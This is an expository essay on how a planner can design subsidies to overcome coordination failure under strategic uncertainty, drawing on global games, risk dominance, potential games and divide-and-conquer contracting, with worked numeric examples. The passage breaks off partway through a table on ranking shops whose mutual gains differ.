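# Designing Subsidies for Coordination Games under Strategic Uncertainty

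## The planner's problem in a coordination game

In a coordination game, an action benefits each participant more when more of the others take it. The game can settle on a good or a bad outcome, and people can get stuck in the bad one even though they would all prefer the good one. Governments, firms and other organisations try to prevent this by paying people to take the action. Economists call whoever offers the payments the planner. The planner must decide how much to pay, to whom and on what terms, when no participant can be sure what the others will do.

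Problems of this form are common. A payment app is of little use to someone whose friends don't have it, and Fernando Alvarez and his co-authors found sizable effects of this kind in the spread of SINPE, an app that the Central Bank of Costa Rica developed. In a bank run, depositors who would otherwise leave their money in the bank withdraw it because they expect others to. Joint investment works the same way. A shop gains more from a new mall if other shops move in too, and Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, point out that mall developers use rent discounts to bring the shops together. Heijmans and Moura (2023), in *Pandemic Policy in a Global Game*, model regions that can each bear a cost to fight an infection but succeed only if enough of them do. In macroeconomics, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025), in *Coordinating business cycles*, build a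 theory of booms and slumps on firms that want to produce when other firms produce.

### Four firms and two equilibria

In a small case of the model in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023), four firms decide simultaneously whether to invest. A firm that stays out gets 0. A firm that invests gets x + w(n) − 10, where 10 is the cost of investing and n is the number of other firms that invest. The spillover, w(n) = 4n, is what an investing firm gains from the others' investment. The term x covers everything else that affects the profit, such as the state of demand, and is the same for all four firms. At x = 0, the payoffs are as follows:

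| Other firms investing (n) | Spillover w(n) | Payoff from investing | Benefit the firm's investment confers on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If all four firms invest, each earns 2, and a firm that withdrew would get 0, so this is an equilibrium. If none invests, each gets 0, and a firm that invested alone would lose 10, so this is also an equilibrium. There is no equilibrium in which only some firms invest. If three invest, for instance, each of them loses 2 and would do better by withdrawing, while the fourth would earn 2 by joining.

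Whether both equilibria exist depends on x. When all firms invest, each earns x + 2, so none wants to leave as long as x is at least −2. When none invests, a lone investor would earn x − 10, so none wants to invest as long as x is at most 10. Both equilibria therefore exist for every x between −2 and 10. Outside that range, each firm has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. That action is to invest when x is above 10 and to stay out when x is below −2.

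When x exceeds −2, every firm earns more if all invest than if none does, and the gap grows with x. At x = 9, each firm would earn 11 if all invested, but "none invest" is still an equilibrium because a firm that invested alone would lose 1.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, separated two features that produce this pattern. Spillovers occur when one player's action changes the others' payoffs. Actions are strategic complements when one player doing more makes it the others' best response to do more as well. Cooper and John showed that a game of their type cannot have several symmetric equilibria without strategic complementarity, though complementarity alone does not guarantee them. For example, the four firms' actions are just as complementary at x = 11, where only one equilibrium exists. When there are several equilibria and the spillovers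 are positive, everyone prefers the equilibria with more activity. A coordination failure occurs when the players are stuck in a worse equilibrium because no player gains by changing their action alone.

### Strategic uncertainty

Suppose every firm knows that x = 0 and knows that the others know it. Even with no uncertainty about payoffs, a firm cannot decide whether to invest without guessing what the other three will do. If it thinks each of them will invest with probability p, it expects a spillover of 12p, so investing is worthwhile only if 12p is at least 10, which means p must be at least five-sixths. Each of the other three must be just as confident about the rest, including this firm. (There is a third equilibrium in which every firm invests with probability exactly five-sixths and all are indifferent, but a slight rise in confidence would lead them all to invest, and a slight fall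 would lead none of them to.)

This is strategic uncertainty, which Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, define as uncertainty about the actions and beliefs of others, including their beliefs about beliefs. They start with a thought experiment from 2000, in which the economist Larry Summers asked an audience to imagine that they had all lent him money. A lender who has put in $10 and leaves it in earns $1 if Summers stays solvent and loses the $10 if he goes bankrupt. A lender who withdraws today neither gains nor loses. In the first version, a single withdrawal would bankrupt him. In the second, he can repay everyone as long as no more than a third of the lenders withdraw. Both versions have one equilibrium in which everyone stays and another in which everyone withdraws. Summers nevertheless expected the lenders to withdraw in the first version, because someone would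 suspect that someone else would be cautious. He thought the equilibrium in which everyone stays was much more robust in the second.

The same contrast appears among the four firms. At x = 0, a firm needs to be five-sixths confident that each of the others will invest, and at x = 9 it needs to be only one-twelfth confident. "All invest" is a Nash equilibrium in both cases, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not distinguish between them. Theories of equilibrium selection, such as risk dominance and global games, are attempts to do so.

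### Why ordinary corrective subsidies fall short

Pigou observed in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists consider the private product of their operations but not the social product, so self-interest misdirects resources wherever the two differ at the margin. The standard remedy for actions that benefit others is a Pigouvian subsidy, which pays each person the value of the benefit her action gives other people. A household that insulates its home, for example, would be paid what the resulting cut in emissions is worth to everyone else.

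This rule does not determine a single subsidy for the four firms, because the benefit a firm confers by investing depends on how many others invest. When the three others are investing, a firm that joins them raises the spillover of each from 8 to 12, a total benefit of 12. When no others are investing, the benefit is 0. A planner who bases the subsidy on what the firms are doing now will therefore pay nothing when no firm invests, which is the situation she wants to change. The benefits in the table match the spillovers only because w(n) rises in equal steps.

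The planner could instead publish the whole schedule in advance, promising each investor 4n if n others invest. An investing firm then gets x + 8n − 10. A lone investor still gets x − 10, so "none invest" remains an equilibrium for every x up to 10. The schedule also does harm when x is low, because "all invest" is now an equilibrium down to x = −14, although the firms would do better to stay out below −2. At x = −5, the four investing firms lose 12 in total before subsidies. The schedule keeps them investing because it pays each firm for the losses its investment spares the others, and if one left, the other three would lose 21 in total instead of 9.

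The Pigouvian subsidy gives the right incentive for small departures from each equilibrium but does not account for the large move from one to the other. Sturm (2023), in *How to Fix a Coordination Failure*, quotes Pigou's observation that an economy can have several peaks, each higher than everything near it, but only one is "the highest hill-top of all." In Sturm's example, two households choose between a traditional sector, where each produces a fixed amount A, and an industrial sector, where each produces L^α, with L the number of households in industry and α a positive number. If A = 1.5 and α = 1, two traditional households produce 3 in total and two industrial ones produce 4, so industry is better. The Pigouvian wage in industry, which adds the marginal spillover to the worker's own product, is (1 + α)L^α. This wage is 4 when both households work in industry and 0 when neither does,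 so two households that start in the traditional sector compare 1.5 with 0 and stay there.

Bandhu and Lahkar (2021), in *Implementation in Large Population Games with Multiple Equilibria*, show that a subsidy that adjusts to people's behaviour can fail to move them out of the bad equilibrium. In their model, a large population adjusts gradually, and the planner keeps adding the current external benefit to everyone's payoff. The state in which everyone chooses zero is still locally stable, so a society that starts near it returns to it. They propose calculating the payment at the efficient outcome instead, using what people report about their own costs, under rules that make honest reporting each person's best choice.

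Applied to the four firms at x = 0, pricing at the efficient outcome means 12 for every investor, whatever the others do. That works, since even a lone investor would then come out 2 ahead. But it costs 48, and it pays for the wrong quantity. A firm's investment is worth 12 to the others, whereas the loss that keeps the firm from moving alone is 10. Once all four invest, there is no remaining gap between private and social interest to correct at x = 0: every firm wants to stay in without any subsidy, and no other combination of choices yields a higher total. The whole difficulty lies in getting there. (Many real cases contain both problems. In Cooper and John's model, where players choose how much effort to make, even the best equilibrium has too little of it.)

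### What the planner can do, and what certainty costs

The literature usually gives the planner limited powers. In Heijmans's model, she publicly promises a payment to each player who takes the action, and she can see who has taken it. She cannot make one player's payment depend directly on what the others do. She makes the offer before anyone knows x and cannot revise it afterwards. *Equity and Efficiency* (Heijmans 2024) applies this kind of planner to team incentives, network effects and other cases.

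A tax on staying out would change incentives by the same amount as a subsidy for investing, and it would involve no payments if everybody invested. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, likewise see a potential role for government even when no transfers may take place in equilibrium. But many planners cannot impose such a tax. A mall developer cannot tax the shops that go elsewhere, and Heijmans and Moura note that nobody can coerce sovereign countries into fighting a disease.

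The most important limit is that the planner cannot simply tell people which equilibrium to play. An announcement leaves the payoffs as they were, and a firm that is only 80 per cent sure that each of the others will heed it does better to stay out. This is true even though "all invest" is better for every firm at x = 0, and no firm has a reason to depart from it once the firms expect it. The economist Scott Barrett, writing on disease control, presumed that regions would try to coordinate on the equilibrium they prefer. If the planner could rely on that, she would not need to pay subsidies. Because she cannot, most work on these subsidies sets a harder test called unique implementation, in which she must choose payments that leave the outcome she wants as the only equilibrium. Sákovics and Steiner relax this goal. Their planner has limited funds and tries only to make successful investment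 more likely, which they call less ambitious than Pigou's aim of the best possible outcome, though the problem is harder because the participants are unsure of one another.

The bluntest way to pass the test is to pay firms enough that they don't need to guess what the others will do. A subsidy of s to every investor lowers both ends of the range with two equilibria, from −2 and 10 to −2 − s and 10 − s. To make investing dominant at x = 0, the planner must bring the upper end down to 0, which takes a subsidy of 10 per firm (strictly, slightly more, because a lone investor is indifferent at exactly 10). All four firms then invest regardless of their beliefs about one another, and the planner pays 40 in total.

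The bill of 40 is five times the joint gain of 8 from moving all four firms from "none invest" to "all invest". The 40 is a transfer, so society does not lose it, but the planner has to raise it, and taxes and borrowing have their own costs. Often she cannot raise that much. Sákovics and Steiner give the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose budget is small compared with the private investment it hopes to influence.

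Each firm also receives far more than it needs. The subsidy of 10 insures it against investing alone, which never happens, so every firm ends up with 12 when 2 would have been enough to keep it investing. Halving the subsidy to 5 does not remove the bad equilibrium, since a lone investor would still lose 5. But it reduces the confidence a firm needs in each of the others from five-sixths to five-twelfths, and each firm knows that the same is true for the others. Schemes that cost less than 40 use the fact that each firm's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Some rank the firms so that those lower down can count on those above them to invest. Others pay every firm a partial subsidy, which is enough once a theory of equilibrium selection restricts what the firms can believe.

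## Deciding which equilibrium to expect

At x = 0, any subsidy between 0 and 10 to each of the four firms leaves both "none invest" and "all invest" as equilibria. Whether a subsidy of 5 is enough depends on which equilibrium the firms will play, and the payoffs and the definition of Nash equilibrium don't determine that. Heijmans therefore argues that a planner cannot separate the design of her policy from equilibrium selection.

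### The best case and the worst case

The most convenient assumption is that the firms will play whichever equilibrium the planner prefers. She would then not have to pay anything at x = 0, but Heijmans notes that economists have been reluctant to assume that planners can choose the equilibrium.

Ilya Segal, Eyal Winter and other economists who study contracts between one principal and several agents have designed payments on the opposite assumption, that the agents will play the equilibrium the planner likes least. The payments must therefore eliminate every bad equilibrium, a requirement called unique implementation. Sákovics and Steiner illustrate it with two investors whose joint project succeeds only if both invest. If investing costs each of them 10 and success is worth 12 to each, the planner has to pay one investor the full 10. The other then invests without payment because she can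 count on the first to invest.

A scheme that survives the worst case has the advantage of also working under every milder assumption. Its drawback, like that of paying every firm 10, is that the planner insures an investor against investing alone, which never happens. To pay less, the planner needs a reason to think investors will be less pessimistic.

### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten offered a selection criterion in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). For a two-person game with two equilibria, they compared what each player would lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of losses. If x is added to the payoff from investing in the two-investor example, as in the four-firm example, an investor who leaves "both invest" loses x + 2, and one who leaves "neither invests" loses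 10 − x. At x = 0 the product is 4 for "both invest" and 100 for "neither invests", so "neither invests" is risk-dominant. The two products are equal at x = 4.

Sákovics and Steiner express the criterion in terms of how confident each investor must be that the other will invest. Each needs to put that probability at (10 − x)/12 or more, and "both invest" is risk-dominant when the two required probabilities add up to less than 1. For identical investors, this means investing is worthwhile even if each thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not. At x = 0, each requires a probability of five-sixths. A total subsidy of 8, divided between them, lowers the sum to 1, compared with the 10 needed in the worst case.

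Harsanyi and Selten's theory put an equilibrium that was better for everybody ahead of a risk-dominant one, so at x = 0 it would have selected "both invest". Harsanyi gave up that priority in 1995. By then other economists had arrived at risk dominance from different starting points, including models of large populations whose members usually choose the best response to what others are doing but occasionally err. The derivation that matters most for subsidies starts from private information.

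### How private signals select an equilibrium

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies two-person, two-action games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. The paper calls this a global game because the players must consider a whole class of games they might be playing. It shows that as the errors vanish, rational players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out the argument for two players and extends it to many, and the argument carries over to the four firms.

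Suppose all values of x are equally likely beforehand. Each firm sees a private signal equal to x plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all the firms know this. A firm with a signal of 7 expects x to be 7, and it thinks each other firm's signal is as likely to be above 7 as below it.

A firm with a signal above 10 expects to profit even if it invests alone, so it invests. A firm with a signal of 9 knows that firms with signals above 10 invest, and it assumes that no others do. Each of the other three firms has about a 24 per cent chance of a signal above 10, which gives an expected spillover of 2.9. The firm therefore expects to earn 9 + 2.9 − 10 = 1.9, so it invests too. By the same calculation, investing is worthwhile at every signal down to 8.4. All firms can work this out, so each can count on any firm with a signal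 above 8.4 to invest, which makes investing worthwhile at some lower signals too.

The same process runs upward from the bottom. A firm with a signal below −2 stays out even if it expects the other three to invest. A firm with a signal slightly above −2 therefore has to allow for the chance that some of the others will stay out, and so it stays out as well. Each round rules out choices that cannot be best given what the earlier rounds have established:

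| Round | Firms invest at signals above | Firms stay out at signals below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 8.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 |

If the other firms invest when their signals exceed k, a firm with signal z expects to earn z + 12Φ((z − k)/√2) − 10 from investing, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ((z − k)/√2) is the probability that a given other firm's signal exceeds k. Each new bound is the z at which this expression equals zero.

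We can see why the two processes meet from where the downward one stops. It stops at a signal k such that a firm with exactly that signal is indifferent when the others invest above k and stay out below it. The number of others that invest is then the number with higher signals than this firm's. The firm's signal carries no information about how it ranks among the four, because the errors all come from the same distribution. The firm is equally likely to have the highest, second-highest, third-highest or lowest signal, so it gives a probability of one quarter to each of 0, 1, 2 and 3 other investors, which is the uniform belief.

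Under the uniform belief, the expected spillover is (0 + 4 + 8 + 12)/4 = 6. A firm with signal k is indifferent when k + 6 − 10 = 0, so k = 4. The upward process must also stop at 4, because its stopping point satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution. Every firm therefore invests if its signal is above this switching point and stays out if it is below. For N identical firms, the switching point equals the cost of investing minus the average of w(0), w(1), …, w(N − 1).

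As the errors shrink, every firm's signal approaches the true x, and the firms almost always act together. With no subsidy, they all invest when x is above 4 and all stay out when x is below 4. Coordination therefore fails between −2 and 4. At x = 3, for example, each firm forgoes a profit of 5 that it would earn if all invested. Between 4 and 10 the firms invest without a subsidy, although "none invest" would be an equilibrium there if everyone knew x exactly. A planner who accepts the theory doesn't need to pay in that range, while one who prepares for the worst has to pay at every x below 10.

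Morris and Shin point out that a firm can reach the right decision by a much simpler method than this reasoning. It can estimate x from its signal, assume that every number of other investors is equally likely, and choose the better action. That assumption is wrong away from the switching point, but the firm still makes the right choice. For example, a firm with a signal of 6 should expect a spillover of about 11, and it would invest even if it expected only 6, as the uniform assumption implies.

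The argument needs surprisingly little doubt, because the size of the errors affects the number of rounds but not the meeting point. With tiny errors and x = 3, every firm can be almost certain that x is above 0, almost certain that the others are almost certain of it, and so on for any finite number of steps. They all still stay out, although investing together would be an equilibrium if it were common knowledge that x was above 0.

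### The potential of the game

A different line of work leads to the same point. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential as a single function of all players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when she alone changes her action. If the potential is 0 when none of the four firms invests, and they then invest one at a time, the first adds x − 10, the second x − 6, the third x − 2 and the fourth x + 2.

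| Number of firms investing | Potential at x = 0 | Potential at x = 4 | Potential at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| 2 | −16 | −8 | −4 |
| 3 | −18 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | −16 | 0 | 8 |

Both equilibria are local peaks of the potential, because no firm can raise it by changing its action alone. Monderer and Shapley suggested the highest peak as the natural choice. When all four firms invest, the potential is 4x − 16, which is above 0 exactly when x is above 4.

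The potential gives the same prediction as the global game because, when everyone invests, it equals the sum of a firm's gains from investing when 0, 1, 2 and 3 others do. That sum is four times the firm's expected gain under the uniform belief. *Global Games I* (Oyama, 2023) shows the same equivalence for a large population, with an integral in place of the sum.

The potential does not measure welfare. At x = 0, the four firms earn 8 in total if they all invest, but the potential is −16. The difference of 24 is the total spillover that newcomers confer on the firms that joined before them, which the potential omits because it includes only each newcomer's own gain. Maximizing the potential can therefore select an outcome that every firm dislikes.

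### Larger games and the shape of the errors

The two-person result also holds when the players have different payoffs. Suppose each of two investors has her own switching point. At her switching point, the first investor thinks the second will invest if the second's signal exceeds the first's by more than a certain amount. At her own switching point, the second thinks the first will invest if the difference is smaller than that amount. The probabilities they assign to each other's investing therefore add up to 1. Each probability must also equal the confidence that the investor holding it needs in order to invest, so the boundary is the one that risk dominance gives.

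*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the result to any number of players and actions. Only one set of strategies survives the elimination as the errors vanish, provided that the actions are strategic complements, a higher state makes higher actions more attractive, and extreme states make the extreme actions dominant.

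Their proof, part of which Oyama (2024) reproduces in *Global Games*, supposes that elimination leaves a gap between the highest and lowest surviving strategies. It then shifts one of them along the scale of signals until the two touch. Where they touch, a player expects the same behaviour from the others as she did before the shift, but at a different state. A higher state makes a higher action strictly more attractive, so the two strategies can agree there only if the gap is zero.

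The equilibrium that survives may, however, depend on the distribution of the errors. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner constructed a two-player game with four actions in which different distributions lead to different equilibria. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2009) collects the known cases. The distribution does not matter when identical players choose between two actions, however many players there are, so it does not matter for the four firms. It also does not matter when two players choose between two actions, even if their payoffs differ. It can matter when three non-identical players each choose between two actions.

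Giancarlo Corsetti and his co-authors found a practical case in a model of currency attacks, where one large trader faces many small ones and the outcome depends on how precise the large trader's information is relative to theirs. A planner who deals with unlike participants may therefore need to know how well informed each of them is. (Sákovics and Steiner avoid the problem in a large class of such games by working with the participants' average belief.)

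Basteck and colleagues also proved that the selection does not depend on the prior distribution of the state or on the payoffs in other states, so it makes no difference whether x stands for demand, input prices or the weather.

The theory can be applied to three lenders who each decide whether to lend one unit to a firm. A lender who keeps her money has 1. One who lends gets back 0 if neither of the others lends, 2/3 if one does and 2 if both do. Under the uniform belief, these three cases are equally likely, so she expects 8/9 from lending. That is less than 1, so nobody lends. Suppose the firm also offers secured loans, which return more than unsecured loans if the project fails and less if it succeeds. With the right terms, a secured loan beats keeping the money under the uniform belief, and an unsecured loan beats a secured one. All three then make unsecured loans. Offering secured loans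 changes the outcome even though nobody takes one, and no outsider has to pay.

### Public information

The uniform belief depends on a firm's signal carrying no information about its rank. A precise public forecast of x makes the signal informative about rank, because a firm whose signal is well below the forecast will suspect that the others have seen higher ones. It can then be confident that they will invest, and if all firms reason this way, there are again several equilibria.

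Morris and Shin worked out how much public information the result can bear. Let τ be the standard deviation of x around the public forecast and σ that of the private errors. With their condition rescaled to the payoffs of the four firms, there is a single equilibrium for every possible forecast as long as

(144σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

τ has to be at least about 1.9 if the private errors have a standard deviation of 1, but it can be as low as 0.58 if their standard deviation is 0.1. For any given forecast, sufficiently precise private information restores the single equilibrium. So the objection limits the cases to which the theory applies, but does not refute it.

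That reply is weaker when there is a market. In 2006 George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed that prices can act as a public signal because they combine what individual traders know. Better private information then also improves the public signal, so several equilibria can persist however precise the private information becomes.

Even when there is only one equilibrium, a forecast can move it far more than the forecast's information about x justifies. With σ = 0.1, τ = 1 and a gloomy forecast of x = 2, the forecast has a weight of only 1 per cent in a firm's estimate of x, but by Morris and Shin's formula it raises the estimate at which firms switch, from 4 to about 5. This happens because each firm knows that the others have seen the same forecast and expects them to be a little more pessimistic than itself. Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to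 overreact to central bank announcements. A planner has to consider it whenever her policy reveals what she knows about x.

Firms may also talk to one another. Morris and Shin discuss a two-player version, from work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris, in which the players can announce their signals before they choose. If a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's investment, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and invest whenever that is best for them jointly. If she does gain, she wants the other to invest regardless of what she plans to do herself, so she can't be relied on to report honestly. The first case applies to the four firms, since a firm that stays out always gets 0. A meeting might therefore achieve what would otherwise take a subsidy, although there is still an equilibrium in which everyone ignores what is said.

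### Other small doubts select other outcomes

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised a deeper objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* (2007), which is that small private errors are only one way to disturb the common knowledge of x. Suppose that each firm believes that x is 3, believes that the others believe it, and so on for a hundred steps, but that the chain of beliefs ends in firms convinced that x is 11. Those firms would invest whatever the others did. A firm that believes x is 3 and expects to face such firms will also invest, since it expects to earn 5. So will a firm that expects to face firms of that second kind, and so on back along the chain to the four actual firms. If the chain ends instead in firms convinced that x is −3, then by the same reasoning all four stay out.

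Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this holds very generally. They assume the possible payoffs are varied enough for every action to be dominant under some of them. Any action that survives elimination under the original beliefs is then the only survivor under some other beliefs, which can be as close to the original ones as one likes. On this view, the global game selects "none invest" at x = 3 because of the kind of doubt chosen for the model, and another kind would have selected "all invest".

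The strongest answer concerns how often such beliefs can arise. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris considered games of incomplete information that have a common prior and in which the payoffs are almost always the original ones. They called an equilibrium of the original game robust if every such game has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave the same way. Takashi Ui proved, for a slightly narrower class of these games, that the outcome with the highest potential is robust. At x = 3 that outcome is "none invest". Optimistic chains can still exist, but in none of the games Ui covers is "all invest" the usual outcome in every equilibrium.

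This reply assumes that the firms share a prior and know how their information arises. Morris and Shin admit that the second assumption is hard to defend literally, since the theory was meant to avoid assuming that everyone knows x. They value the error structure as a manageable way to generate realistic doubts about what others believe. They also show that the mathematics does not depend on private information, because small known differences between participants can have the same effect as private errors. For example, investors might be spread along a line, each knowing exactly how good conditions are at her own location and gaining when her neighbours invest. Those in the best places invest regardless, those in the worst never do, and the two patterns spread toward each other and meet at the same switching point.

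This makes the uniform belief a reasonable working assumption for a planner when the firms are alike and public information is imprecise. She cannot be sure it holds, because she cannot observe what the firms believe about one another's beliefs.

### Introspective equilibrium

Willemien Kets and Alvaro Sandroni start from psychology instead. In their theory, each player has an impulse to take one action or the other, perhaps because its name stands out or custom suggests it. Her first instinct is to follow this impulse. She then realises that the other player also has an impulse, and chooses the best response to it. Next she responds to the other player's best response, and so on. The behaviour this process settles on is called an introspective equilibrium. The players' impulses are correlated, so a player drawn to investing thinks the other probably is too.

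*The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2022) applies the theory to games with two identical players. If the payoffs clearly favour one action, both players take it whatever their impulses. If neither action is clearly favoured and the process lets impulses matter, some players invest and others do not. The two players may then choose different actions, which Kets and colleagues call miscoordination. They distinguish this from coordination failure, in which both players settle on the worse equilibrium. Miscoordination disappears in the limit of a global game.

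In this theory, a subsidy never makes investment less likely, but it can still lower welfare. Its direct effect is the money that investors receive, and its indirect effect is the change in how people play. If the subsidy is large enough to persuade some players to invest but too small to persuade them all, it replaces a coordination failure with miscoordination.

In the two-investor example at x = 0, suppose a subsidy of 1.6 leads both to invest 40 per cent of the time, neither 30 per cent and exactly one 30 per cent. Excluding the subsidy, each investor then averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.7, compared with 0 without the policy. The planner pays each investor 0.88 on average, which leaves each 0.18 ahead, but the planner and investors together are worse off than without the policy.

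Kets and colleagues prove the stronger result that a subsidy can make the players worse off even when they keep it and nobody has to fund it. This happens when the payoffs from failing to match are low enough and investing was not too risky to begin with, so that a small subsidy is enough to start some investment. It requires that a player who stays out suffers when the other invests, so it cannot happen to the two investors above, who can each secure 0 by staying out. In one case that Kets and colleagues plot, each player gets 1 if both invest and 0 if neither does, but if only one invests, that player loses 6 and the other loses 3.

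The two theories therefore predict different outcomes when a subsidy falls slightly short. In a global game with very small errors, a subsidy of 3 to each of the four firms lowers the switching point from 4 to 1. At x = 0 the firms still stay out, and the planner pays nothing. If impulses guide the firms, the same offer might draw in one or two of them, which would lose money while the others stayed out.

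## Guaranteeing participation by ranking the participants

A planner who fears the worst equilibrium can pay three of the four firms less than 10, because once one firm is certain to invest, the others can count on its spillover. Economists call this method divide and conquer. The planner ranks the firms and publicly announces every payment. She pays each firm just enough to make investing worthwhile if every higher-ranked firm invests and no lower-ranked firm does.

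The planner has to know the payoffs to do this, so suppose she and the firms all know that x = 0.

| Firm | Spillover it can count on | Payment | Profit once all four invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Firm 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Firm 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Firm 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

Firm 1 invests whatever the others do. Firm 2 can predict this, so it expects a spillover of at least 4 and needs only 6 more to cover its cost. Firm 3 can likewise predict what Firms 1 and 2 will do, and Firm 4 can predict what all three will do. (Strictly, the payments to Firms 1, 2 and 3 must be slightly higher.) The planner pays 18 in total, less than half the 40 needed to make investing dominant for every firm. If she can tax Firm 4 by 2, the net cost falls to 16, the same as the cost of a partial subsidy of 4 to every firm.

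The total subsidy falls quickly as x rises. At x = 5, Firm 1 needs a subsidy of 5, Firm 2 needs 1, and the others need nothing. At x = 9, a payment of 1 to one firm is enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium.

### Why nothing cheaper is certain to work

If a set of payments leaves "all invest" as the only equilibrium, then "none invest" is not an equilibrium, so some firm must want to invest alone. The planner must pay that firm at least 10. The outcome in which only this firm invests is not an equilibrium either. The firm prefers to keep investing, so one of the other three must want to join it, which takes a payment of at least 6. By the same argument, the planner must pay a third firm at least 2 and the last firm at least −2.

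Every scheme that passes the test therefore ranks the participants, even if the planner did not intend it to. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) states this for any number of participants whose actions are strategic complements. If participants are instead less willing to act when others do, the planner pays nothing extra to guard against the worst equilibrium, because a payment that persuades someone to join when everyone else has joined will also persuade her when fewer have.

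### What coordination and discrimination are worth to the planner

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines two restrictions on a principal who deals with many agents. One stops her from steering the agents to the equilibrium she prefers, and the other stops her from offering them different contracts. The restrictions reduce total trade if agents are more eager to deal with her when others do, but have little or no effect if agents are less eager when others do.

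At x = 0, a planner who could choose the equilibrium could charge each of the four firms 2 and collect 8. If she can't choose it, she pays 16, even if she can tax Firm 4. If she must also make all the firms the same offer, she pays 40, because each firm must get the 10 needed to persuade one firm to invest alone. A planner who can't choose the equilibrium and values the firms' investment at 20 would therefore go ahead only if she could make the firms different offers.

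Segal nevertheless found that both restrictions typically reduce inefficiency. An application in *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows how they can do so. A monopolist offers buyers money to sign contracts that stop them from buying from a rival, and the rival is less likely to enter the market if more buyers sign. Suppose there are three buyers and the rival enters unless at least two sign. Competition would be worth 12 to each buyer, and the monopolist earns 10 from each buyer if the rival stays out.

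If the monopolist can coordinate the buyers, all three sign for nothing, since each sees that the other two signatures will keep the rival out anyway. If it can't, it pays two buyers 12 each and the third nothing, and still makes 30 − 24 = 6. If it must make everyone the same offer, it would have to pay 36 to earn 30, so it gives up. The buyers then get competition, which is worth more to them than the monopoly is to the monopolist.

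Divide and conquer is therefore as useful for exploiting people as for helping them. Segal's 1999 paper attributes the distortions caused by a principal who can coordinate agents to effects on people who do not trade with her. There are no such effects in the case of the four firms because, unlike a buyer, a firm that stays out gets 0 whatever the others do, so restricting the planner can only prevent worthwhile investment.

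### Teams paid only if the project succeeds

Employers often can't see who has made an effort. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) studies a team whose members receive bonuses only if their joint project succeeds. Each worker has one task. A worker who makes the effort, at a cost of c, completes it for certain, and one who shirks completes it with probability α. The project fails if any task fails, so its chance of success is α raised to the power of the number of shirkers.

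With three workers and α = 1/2, one worker's effort raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4 if the other two shirk, but from 1/2 to 1 if they both work. The bonus a worker needs is c divided by this increase. If c = 1, the bonus is 8 when nobody else works, 4 when one other worker does and 2 when both do. Paying everyone 2 makes "all work" an equilibrium, but "all shirk" is also one. The cheapest bonuses that rule out shirking are 8, 4 and 2, even though the workers are identical.

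Equal bonuses waste money when the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Suppose two workers receive the same bonus in a scheme that rules out shirking. One of them comes later in the scheme's ranking, so he can count on at least one more colleague to work than the other can. His effort therefore adds more to the chance of success, and a smaller bonus would persuade him to work. Winter proved that the cheapest scheme gives every worker a different bonus if and only if the technology has increasing returns.

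Lecture slides by Winter (2024), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, compare the team with a single worker who does all three tasks and so has no colleagues to be unsure about. Any bonus above 3/(1 − 1/8), or about 3.43, makes doing all the tasks better for this worker than doing none, whereas the team's bonuses total 14.

A firm may be able to choose its technology. *Incentives and discrimination* (Hatakeyama, 2025) describes two consultants who have to produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one of the documents, the project is worthless unless both work. If each does half of both, one consultant's effort alone gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Hatakeyama proved that a firm free to choose among a wide range of technologies would pay identical workers equally. Each worker's bonus is inversely proportional to how much their effort increases the chance of success. These increases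 can add up to at most 1, and the total of the bonuses is smallest when the increases are equal. In an example with three workers and an effort cost of 10, each gets 30, for a total of 90. This is half of what the firm would pay with one of the complementary technologies in the same example.

### Ranking participants who affect one another differently

The planner can rank identical firms in any order. The order matters in a mall, where a small shop gains a lot from a famous anchor store and the anchor gains little in return. Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, worked out the best order when a participant's gain from the others is the sum of her gains from each.

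In any pair, the planner can reduce the payment to the lower-ranked participant by what that participant gains from the higher-ranked one. She therefore wants whoever gains more to rank lower. Bernstein and Winter describe the comparison as a tournament match in which A beats B if B gains more from A's participation than A gains from B's. If the results are consistent, the winner of each match ranks above the loser.

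They may not be consistent. Suppose three shops each need 10 to open alone, and their gains from one another are as follows:

| Pair | Gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B gains 5 from A; A gains 2 from B | A wins by 3 |
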